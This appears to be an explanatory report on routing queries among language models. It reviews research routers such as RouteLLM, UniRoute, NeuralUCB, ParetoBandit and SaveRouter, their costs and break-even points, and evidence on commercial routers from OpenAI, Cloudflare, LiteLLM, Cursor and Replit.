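A router that has learned to recognise topics will also go wrong when the difficulty of the queries changes within a topic. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, built a benchmark called DSC to test for this. It includes queries that should be easy enough for a weak model, such as short programs from the early chapters of a textbook and sums with a single arithmetic operation. They tested three versions of RouteLLM, mostly with GPT-4o as the strong model and Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B as the weak one. They also tested two commercial routers from Amazon, one for Meta's models and one for Anthropic's. The table shows the share of queries that each router sent to its strong model:

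| Router | Simple code | Easy LeetCode problems | Simple maths | Writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 20% |
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 100% | 100% | 98% | 45% |
| RouteLLM, language model classifier | 92% | 100% | 100% | 55% |
| Amazon, Meta models | 32% | 24% | 70% | 75% |
| Amazon, Anthropic models | 30% | 7% | 64% | 70% |

The RouteLLM versions sent nearly all coding and maths queries to GPT-4o, however easy they were. Amazon's routers sent much less code to their strong models, but still sent them about two-thirds of the one-step sums.

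Two further tests suggest that topic is the cause. When Kassem and colleagues added coding or maths keywords to queries on other subjects, 98% of those queries switched to the strong model. When they raised the router's threshold from 0.6 to 0.8, the share of maths queries going to the strong model dropped from 100% to zero, so the operator could move maths queries between the models only as a block.

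The waste is harder to measure because Kassem and colleagues don't report both models' scores on each set. They define a simple query as one that the weak model answers as well as the strong one. Llama 3 8B may well have failed some of the LeetCode problems, and sending those to GPT-4o would have been correct.

Newer routers have the same weakness. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) reports that the correlation between a query's difficulty and the strength of the chosen model was 0.20 or less for every commercial router tested. Most of the routers sent nearly all the queries from any one dataset to the same model. Routing by topic can also send safety-sensitive requests to weaker models.

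### Adding a model without retraining

Many routers learn a separate set of weights for each model, so adding a model means training again. Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, avoid this with UniRoute, which describes every model by a short list of error rates. It works in four steps:

1. UniRoute turns a large collection of queries into embeddings and sorts them into clusters. These queries need no scored answers.
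2. It assigns each query in a much smaller scored set to the nearest cluster.
3. When a new model arrives, the operator runs it once on the scored set. UniRoute records the model's error rate in each cluster.
4. For a new query, UniRoute finds the nearest cluster and picks the model with the lowest value of error rate + λ × cost.

Suppose the ten queries in the example form two clusters, five on coding and five on maths. Large's error rates are 0 on coding and 0.4 on maths, and Middle's are 0.4 and 0.2. A new model costs 3 cents a query and solves all five coding queries but only two of the maths queries, so its error rates are 0 and 0.6. It matches Large in coding at less than a third of the price and does worse than Middle in maths. The router therefore sends coding queries to the new model and leaves maths with Middle. Testing the new model on the ten queries costs 30 cents, and the other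 models don't need to be rescored.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested this on models they had not used to build the router. They built it with a random two-thirds of a collection of 112 models and routed only among the rest, more than 30 models. UniRoute almost matched a router trained on all 112. It also did better than nearest-neighbour search, which can use only the small scored set and not the larger collection.

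UniRoute has a proven limit on how much accuracy it can lose compared with an ideal router. The loss depends on how far a model's error rate on individual queries differs from its average in the cluster. If a cluster mixes easy and hard coding problems, UniRoute will therefore misestimate the model's error rate on both.

Routing is harder when both the models and the questions are new. When Jitkrittum and colleagues built the clusters from Chatbot Arena queries and tested on a different collection, the standard version of their method reached at most 54.5% accuracy, against 52.1% for nearest neighbours. A version that grouped queries by seven yes-or-no traits related to difficulty reached 55.8%. It was the only one to match the most accurate single model, at 97% of that model's cost.

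UniRoute's strength is its flexibility more than its accuracy. When Lai and colleagues compared it with other routers on fixed pools, it matched the best single model for less money on only two of four benchmarks. But its method can improve other routers. Xue and colleagues combined it with R2-Router, which also chooses the answer's length, and added five unseen models to a pool of six. The combination matched the best model in the pool for 80% less money than UniRoute alone needed.

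*RLCascadeRouter* (2026) describes a router that skips even the round of scoring by reading a written description of each model. When the researchers replaced the three models it used most, including GPT-5, without retraining it, its average score fell from 59.3% to 54.0%. A router retrained on the new pool would have scored about 60.6%, over 6 points more than the one relying on descriptions alone, so one round of scoring is probably worth paying for.

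### Routers that learn from use

UniRoute won't detect a provider's unannounced change to a model, because the stored error rates stay the same until someone measures them again. A router that learns from live results can detect the change, and the same updates also correct contaminated estimates.

Researchers treat routing under these changes as a contextual bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". The gambler sees the payout only from the machine just played, and so must sometimes try the others. The "context" is the query, which the router reads before choosing a model.

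A common solution is to give each model a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted reward + β × uncertainty.

Suppose Middle has an average reward of 0.55 over 100 queries, and a new model has 0.50 over four. If uncertainty is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tries, and β is 0.5, Middle scores 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60 and the new model scores 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the router tries the new model. If the new model's average stays at 0.50, its score falls to 0.60 after 25 tries, and the router goes back to Middle.

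*Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (Tsai and Tran, 2026) uses a neural network to predict the reward from the query and the model. The reward is the answer's quality, reduced by a factor that grows with cost. The router also uses the network's internal numbers to estimate uncertainty, and a second output to decide whether to explore on a given query. When it doesn't explore, it picks the model with the highest predicted reward.

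One study simulated live use with the 36,497 queries and 11 models in Hu and colleagues' outcome matrix. The router handled the queries in 20 batches, received only the results of the models it chose, and retrained after each batch.

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Cheapest model | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 0.35 to 0.36 |
| Random choice | 0.31 to 0.33 |

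NeuralUCB cost about a third as much as a policy that chose purely for quality, though its answers were noticeably worse.

These comparisons are too weak to show that NeuralUCB is worth using. Tsai and Tran don't report the reward from always using the best single model. RouteLLM is a poor substitute for that baseline, because they had it choose between the models with the highest and lowest average rewards. The highest-reward model alone would presumably have earned at least as much as the cheapest model, so RouteLLM did much worse than the stronger of its own two models. NeuralUCB's reward also stayed almost level after the first batch, so it showed little sign of continuing to learn. The models and prices never changed during the test, so it doesn't show whether NeuralUCB can adapt when they do.

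Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, tested adaptation directly. ParetoBandit keeps average spending within a budget and gradually forgets old results, so that one from 1,000 queries ago has only about 5% of its original weight. The pool was Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each test changed one thing partway through:

- **A price cut.** Gemini's price fell to almost nothing for 608 queries. ParetoBandit used it more, and average quality rose by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1 under the tightest budget. When the old price returned, spending went back to within 5% of the budget. A version without budget control spent up to 5.5 times the limit.
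- **An unannounced drop in quality.** Mistral's scores fell by about 18% with no change in price. Its share of queries fell from 71% to 50% under a medium budget. After its quality recovered, its share had reached only 54% by the end of the test, 608 queries later.
- **A new model.** ParetoBandit sent 20 queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash to get started. When Flash was good and cheap, the router adopted it within about 142 queries in all 80 runs. When Flash was bad, the router rejected it every time.

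The router is slow to return to Mistral because it receives results only from the model it chooses. When it uses a model less, it takes longer to detect that the model has improved.

Real use would be harder than these tests, in which a language model scored every answer immediately. Most users never say whether an answer was right, and exploration uses real customers' queries. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a compromise in which the router starts with a complete outcome matrix and then either stays fixed or keeps learning from use. Starting with the matrix avoids most early mistakes, but the operator has to pay for it.

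### How long profiling takes to pay for itself

The operator recovers the cost of profiling once the router has answered enough queries:

break-even point = cost of profiling / (cost per query of the best single model − cost per query of the router).

In the ten-query example, the rule that splits coding from maths broke even after 50 queries. If Large's price halves to 5 cents, the rule costs 4.5 cents per query and Large alone costs 5. The saving shrinks from 3 cents to half a cent per query, so the break-even point rises to 300 queries. A price cut can therefore make a router hardly worth having, even when the router adjusts to it correctly.

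Figures from Li and colleagues' tests of 13 leading models imply that running all 13 on the profiling queries cost roughly $1,580. The router, Avengers-Pro, matched GPT-5's accuracy on the test queries and cost about $40 less. At that rate, it would have to answer about 17 times as many queries as the profiling set contained to recover the cost of profiling.

SaveRouter, by Lai and colleagues, shortens this period by buying fewer labels. It runs only four models on each profiling query, choosing those that look strong or have few results so far, and estimates the rest. That amounts to 33% to 41% of the labels on four benchmarks. The table gives the number of queries each router needs to break even while matching the best single model's quality:

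| Benchmark | SaveRouter | Fastest router using all labels | SaveRouter's running cost, compared with the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMRouterBench | 5,300 | 11,500 | 23% |
| MMR-Bench | 18,200 | 34,100 | 78% |
| RouterBench | 42,600 | 326,400 | 68% |
| MixInstruct | 1.23 million | 11.63 million | 94% |

The break-even points differ so much because profiling costs and savings both vary between the datasets. On LLMRouterBench, SaveRouter's profiling cost as much as sending about 4,000 queries to the best single model, and routing then saved 77% of that model's cost per query. On MixInstruct, which has about nine times as many profiling queries, profiling cost as much as about 79,000 queries to the best single model, and routing saved only 6% per query.

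SaveRouter's lead may be somewhat overstated. Lai and colleagues used the test results to pick each router's cheapest successful setting, and SaveRouter had more than 200 settings. Much of the benefit comes from buying fewer labels. On LLMRouterBench, picking the four models at random broke even after 3,800 queries, sooner than picking them with SaveRouter's method, although the resulting router cost more to run.

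A small service may need even fewer than four labels per query. With one label per query on LLMRouterBench, SaveRouter broke even after about 1,300 queries, and its running cost was 24% of the best single model's, compared with 23% with four labels. At that difference, the three extra labels would pay for themselves only after about 400,000 queries, though they raised the router's highest achievable accuracy from 62.2% to 63.4%.

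Learning from live results doesn't remove the cost of labels. Lai and colleagues also tested BaRP, a bandit router. It needed 114,000 queries to break even on LLMRouterBench, but it went through the profiling queries 100 times, and they counted the cost of a new answer each time. Reusing stored answers would cut the break-even point to between 10,000 and 16,000 queries, about the same as for ordinary routers.

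Whether a router pays for itself also depends on how soon its estimates go out of date. At 1,000 queries a day, SaveRouter would recover its costs on RouterBench in about six weeks. Among the routers that use all the labels, the quickest to recover its costs would take nearly 11 months, and by then the provider might have replaced most of the models in the pool.

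## How well do routers in commercial products perform?

Several companies now sell routers that handle live traffic, but most of the evidence about them comes from the companies themselves. In one independent test, OpenRouter's automatic router scored well below GPT-5. A vendor's results can still be useful if they include enough detail for outsiders to check them.

### GPT-5's router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025 as a system of several models. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router's choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the task needed tools, and requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on live signals, including when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred and whether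 answers were correct. Once users reached their usage limits, smaller "mini" versions of the models handled their queries.

OpenAI's launch post gives no score for the router. Its benchmark results come from models set to high reasoning effort, which OpenAI calls the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. These results don't show how often the router picked the right model, or how much accuracy users lost when it picked the fast one.

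Many users disliked the change. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes complaints about a lack of control and worse performance. One company founder told Goldman, "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." Some users suspected that OpenAI was steering costly requests to cheaper models, according to The Decoder. But the router wasn't the only cause of the anger, because OpenAI had also removed popular older models such as GPT-4o and cut paying users' allowance of reasoning requests.

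OpenAI responded within about a week. It restored GPT-4o for paying users, fixed faults in the routing, raised the limit on reasoning requests and let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. Over the next year it removed most of the automatic switching:

- **December 2025.** OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for users on the free plan and the cheap Go plan, as Gizmodo reported.
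- **March 2026.** It moved the Auto mode for paying users into a settings menu.
- **September 2026.** It retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

OpenAI seems to have rolled back the router for free users because of speed and cost. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had raised their use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, and that this hurt the number of daily users because people preferred fast answers to better ones. The router was also making the service more expensive to run. This doesn't show that it chose the wrong questions for reasoning, since a router that weighs only quality and price can choose well on both and still annoy people by making them wait.

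ChatGPT users now mostly choose the thinking level themselves. On paid plans, the same model, GPT-6 Sol, powers four levels from Instant to Extra High, and newer versions of the menu offer GPT-6.2 at the same levels. This is close to the single model that OpenAI said in 2025 it planned to build, except that the user decides how long it thinks. OpenAI notes that on Plus and Pro, asking Instant to "think harder" no longer changes the level. ChatGPT Business can still add reasoning automatically while Instant is selected, and ChatGPT can switch automatically on any plan for safety reasons.

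### Cloudflare's Auto Router

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs AI Gateway, a service that passes requests from applications to model providers. On September 30, 2026, it added a router that weighs expected quality against token costs, according to Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026). InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026) reports that a classifier scores each request on complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In Cloudflare's own test, the router's success rate was ten points lower than Claude Opus 5.5's, and it cost a third as much.

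Whether the router is worth using depends on whether the buyer can detect its failures. Suppose that on 100 tasks, Opus costs $10 and succeeds on 80, while the router costs $3.33 and succeeds on 70. If a reliable check caught the router's 30 failures, rerunning them on Opus at 10 cents each would bring the total to $6.33, still 37% less than using Opus for everything. Without a check, the buyer would spend only $3.33 but have ten more failed tasks than with Opus alone.

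Opus 5.5 is a strong baseline, because Anthropic had released it only eight days before the router came out. But a single mid-priced model might also score ten points below Opus at a third of the cost, so the two figures don't show that routing was necessary.

InfoQ also reports that practitioners have questioned how the stakes score would work in a long agent session, where the risk of a request often depends on earlier messages. For example, "Yes, go ahead" looks trivial on its own but might approve deleting a database.

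Cloudflare's *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026) describes savings on the company's internal AI code reviewer. The 68% reflects both routing and better use of stored input, so it doesn't measure the benefit of routing alone.

### LiteLLM's test on 300 prompts

LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* compares two of the company's own routers on 120 chat messages, 90 reasoning questions and 90 coding tasks. The routers choose among three Gemini models: a flagship, the mid-priced Gemini 3 Flash and the cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. As a vendor, LiteLLM has an interest in good results, but it publishes enough detail to expose weaknesses in its routers.

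The semantic router compares each prompt with labelled examples that show when the cheap model is good enough, and otherwise uses the flagship. The rule-based router scores a prompt's complexity from features such as code and words that suggest reasoning. LiteLLM set up both routers using 100 separate prompts.

A judging model from another company compared each answer with the flagship's. A tie counted as half a win, so a win rate of 50% means equal quality. A program checked the answers to reasoning questions against stored answers.

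| Policy | Win rate against flagship | Reasoning questions right (of 90) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship for everything | 50.0% | 82 | $9.32 |
| Semantic router, cautious setting | 48.2% | 82 | $4.89 |
| Semantic router, cheaper setting | 46.8% | 82 | $3.89 |
| Flash-Lite for everything | 43.7% | 81 | $0.25 |
| Rule-based router | 41.5% | 71 | $3.89 |
| Rule-based router's choices, shuffled | 39.2% | 68 | $3.78 |
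| Gemini 3 Flash for everything | 37.5% | 63 | about $3.48 |

The semantic router saved about 58% and kept more quality than the rule-based router. But Flash-Lite alone also beat the rule-based router, for a sixteenth of the price, and scored within one reasoning question of the flagship.

The rule-based router did badly mainly because it sent most prompts to Gemini 3 Flash. That model cost 14.1 times as much as Flash-Lite and gave worse answers, partly because it wrote 981,308 tokens of hidden reasoning while Flash-Lite wrote none. The complexity score also barely predicted when Flash-Lite would fail. The router sent 97% of chat messages to Flash-Lite, but the judge found Flash-Lite good enough on only half of chat messages, compared with 90% of reasoning questions.

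As evidence that the semantic router chooses well, LiteLLM cites its lead of 7.7 to 9.0 points over the shuffled choices. This control is too easy to beat, because it sends as many prompts to Gemini 3 Flash as the rule-based router does. A better control would choose randomly between only the flagship and Flash-Lite. Sending a random 40% of prompts to the flagship and the rest to Flash-Lite would cost about $3.89, the same as the semantic router's cheaper setting, and would have an expected win rate of 46.2%, compared with the router's 46.8%. At the cautious setting, the router beats a random mix of the same cost by 1.3 points. Nearly all of the router's success therefore seems to come from avoiding one bad model, Gemini 3 Flash.

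The win rates are also imprecise. The judge changed its verdict on 32% of pairs when LiteLLM reversed the order of the answers, and nobody ran the code it judged.

### LiteLLM's test on agent tasks

LiteLLM also tested its routers on 21 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent works on a problem using the command line. For each request within a task, the router could choose Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

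| Policy | Tasks solved (of 21) | Cost | Input read from cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router with GPT-5.4-mini as classifier | 16 | $14.34 | 78% |
| Opus 5 alone | 16 | $19.74 | 89% |
| Rule-based router | 14 | $11.11 | 83% |
| Sonnet 5 alone | 12 | $9.76 | 93% |
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 7 | $4.24 | 93% |

The best router matched Opus at 27% lower cost, including the classifier. Sending a random 46% of the tasks to Opus and the rest to Sonnet would have cost the same as the router and solved about 14 tasks. This is better evidence for routing than the 300-prompt test because the router beat a random mix of good models and this test measured completed work.

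The lead over the random mix is only about two tasks. With 21 tasks, a score of 16 is consistent with a true success rate from about 55% to 89%. LiteLLM also tried five router set-ups, which solved between 13 and 16 tasks, and the headline result is the best of the five. The 21 tasks are those that all eight policies completed without technical errors, so they may not be typical of the full benchmark.

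### What switching costs in a long session

A language model has to process the whole conversation again at every turn. Providers reduce the cost by storing the processed text in a prompt cache for a few minutes or an hour and charging less to reuse it. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens for ordinary input, $5 for writing to the cache and $0.20 for reading from it (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). But TrueFoundry, another vendor of routing software, points out that each cache belongs to one model, so a model that takes over mid-conversation has to read the full history at the higher price.

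Switching to a cheaper model for a short reply can cost more than staying with the current one when the session is long. Suppose a coding session with Opus 5.5 has reached 200,000 tokens. Opus can reread them from its cache for 4 cents. GPT-6.2 Sol's list prices are half of Opus's, but it has no cache of the session, so reading the same text costs 40 cents. Sol charges $10 less per million output tokens, so switching saves money only if the reply is longer than 36,000 tokens. If the session returns to Opus after its cache has expired, storing the history again costs another dollar.

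Lo, an engineer at LiteLLM, argues that this problem is smaller in practice. In *Cut 69% Costs Stacking Auto-Routing on Prompt Caching*, Lo examined 4,684 cases in which a session returned to a model it had used before. With a one-hour cache, the stored text was still available in 99.3% of these cases. This figure excludes a session's first visit to each model, when the cache is always empty. Routing with caching cost 37% to 69% less than using one frontier model with caching, with the smallest saving on records of real agent sessions and the largest on simulated chats. Routing without caching cost about four times as much as one model with caching. These comparisons cover cost but not quality.

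Switching can also go wrong because the router reads too little of the conversation. Lo's *Auto Router v1.97* reports that the accuracy of LiteLLM's classifier on follow-up messages rose from 14% to 78% when it began to read three earlier turns as well as the latest message. More context didn't always help. On the Terminal-Bench tasks, with an older classifier, adding earlier user messages raised the number solved from 14 to 16, but a longer window that included the agent's replies lowered it to 13.

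The conversation may also be too long for the new model. Lo notes in *Auto-Router* that even a very simple question can't go to a small model 300,000 tokens into a coding session.

### Cursor's router

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, launched a router for business customers in July 2026. O'Keefe and Volkov describe its two stages in *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*. First, a predictor called Compass estimates whether the user will be satisfied with the response. If the request looks easy, the router sends it to Grok, the cheap model in the pool. Otherwise, the router classifies the work by area, type of task and other features, then picks a stronger model, such as Sol for planning or Fable for debugging.

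A stronger model is eligible for a type of work only if Cursor is about 75% confident that it does that work better than Grok. This is a low bar, because a model no better than Grok would pass about a quarter of the time by luck, and Cursor compares several models on many types of work. Among the eligible models, the router picks the mix with the largest expected gain within a budget.

Cursor learns these strengths from hundreds of thousands of live requests, which avoids the problem of memorised benchmark questions. It infers that users are satisfied when they move on to a new task and dissatisfied when they correct the agent. Users seemed satisfied with 96% of the requests that Compass rated most likely to succeed and 71% of those it rated least likely, so its predictions are informative.

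Cursor tested the router on live traffic, randomly assigning requests to different policies, and counted the cost of cache misses. At launch, the router's Intelligence mode came close to Fable on satisfaction at about 60% lower cost, and its Balance mode beat Opus 4.8 at about 36% lower cost. O'Keefe and Volkov later put these savings at 68% and 41%.

In one case, the saving was smaller when measured per commit (a saved set of changes to a program). A commit cost $6.76 with Intelligence mode and $12.69 with Fable, a saving of 47% instead of 60%. Developers may have needed more requests per commit with the router, or may have used it for different work. With Balance mode, a commit cost $4.63, 37% less than the $7.34 with Opus 4.8.

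These reported comparisons mainly measure satisfaction, not correctness. A developer can move on without noticing a bug, and Cursor used the same signal to train the router and to evaluate it. Cursor also tracks how much of the generated code stays in the program, and a plausible wrong answer is less likely to score well on that measure.

Cursor's claim that early customers saved 30% to 50% is weaker evidence because it compares their actual bills with what the same traffic would have cost at Opus 4.8's prices, but Opus might have used more or fewer tokens to do the same work.

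### Replit's router

Replit, a service for building apps by describing them, introduced its router in August 2026. In *Intelligent Model Routing* (2026), Replit claims the same output quality as the previous version of its Max Mode at 65% lower cost "in our testing". The announcement doesn't name the models, describe the tasks or say how Replit measured quality, so nobody outside Replit can check the claim. The baseline is an older Replit product, not a single model, so some of the saving could come from cheaper models or other improvements rather than from routing.

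### Comparing the vendors' evidence

| Test | Pool | Baseline | Tasks | Costs counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, prompts | Three Gemini models | The flagship | 300 public prompts | Chosen model's tokens, not the router |
| LiteLLM, agents | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 | Opus 5 | 21 public tasks | All models with caching, and the classifier |
| Cursor | Several, including Grok, Sol, Opus and Fable | Opus 4.8, Fable and Sol | Live coding requests | Models' tokens, including cache misses |
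| Replit | Not named | Older Max Mode | Not described | Not itemised |

LiteLLM's tests are the easiest to repeat because the tasks are public. Cursor's tests are closest to real work and far larger, but only Cursor has the data.

How much a router saves depends heavily on the baseline. At launch, Cursor's Intelligence mode was about 60% cheaper than Fable but cost nearly the same as Opus 4.8. Cursor later added Opus 5 to the router's pool, but O'Keefe and Volkov still compare Balance mode with Opus 4.8, so some of the improvement may come from the newer model rather than from routing. Opus 5 alone would be a fairer baseline.

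Savings from live deployments have a similar weakness. Lo's *51% Cost Savings Reported From a Live Production Deployment* reports that a LiteLLM customer saved $12,249 over more than 270,000 requests, compared with an estimated bill of $23,985 for using the flagship throughout. By that standard, a buyer in the 300-prompt test could have saved 97% without a router by using Flash-Lite for every prompt.

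### Seeing and overriding the choice

Users have reason to want to know which model answered, partly because it can affect their bill. On Cursor's forum, a customer complained that "Auto" had meant a cheap flat rate until the new router arrived. The customer's setting then changed to Balance mode, which charges the price of whichever model the router picks. Others asked to block particular models or avoid faster versions that cost more. Cursor lets administrators show or hide the chosen model, but only Enterprise customers can restrict which models the router can choose.

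Replit tells users when their work is moving from its free mode to one that may cost money, and lets them stay in the free one. Core and Pro subscribers can also pick a model themselves. Since November 2026, Cloudflare has let developers define their own pool of models and call it by a single name, according to Releasebot's *AI Gateway Updates & Release Notes*.

Knowing which model answered also helps users interpret a bad answer. They can try a stronger model if a cheap one wrote it, but if the strongest model wrote it, they may need to rephrase the question or check the work themselves. Users also know things that the router can't get from the query, such as whether a program is a weekend experiment or controls payments.

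A manual override can also improve the router, since it shows that the user was unhappy with the router's choice. OpenAI used these overrides to train GPT-5's router.
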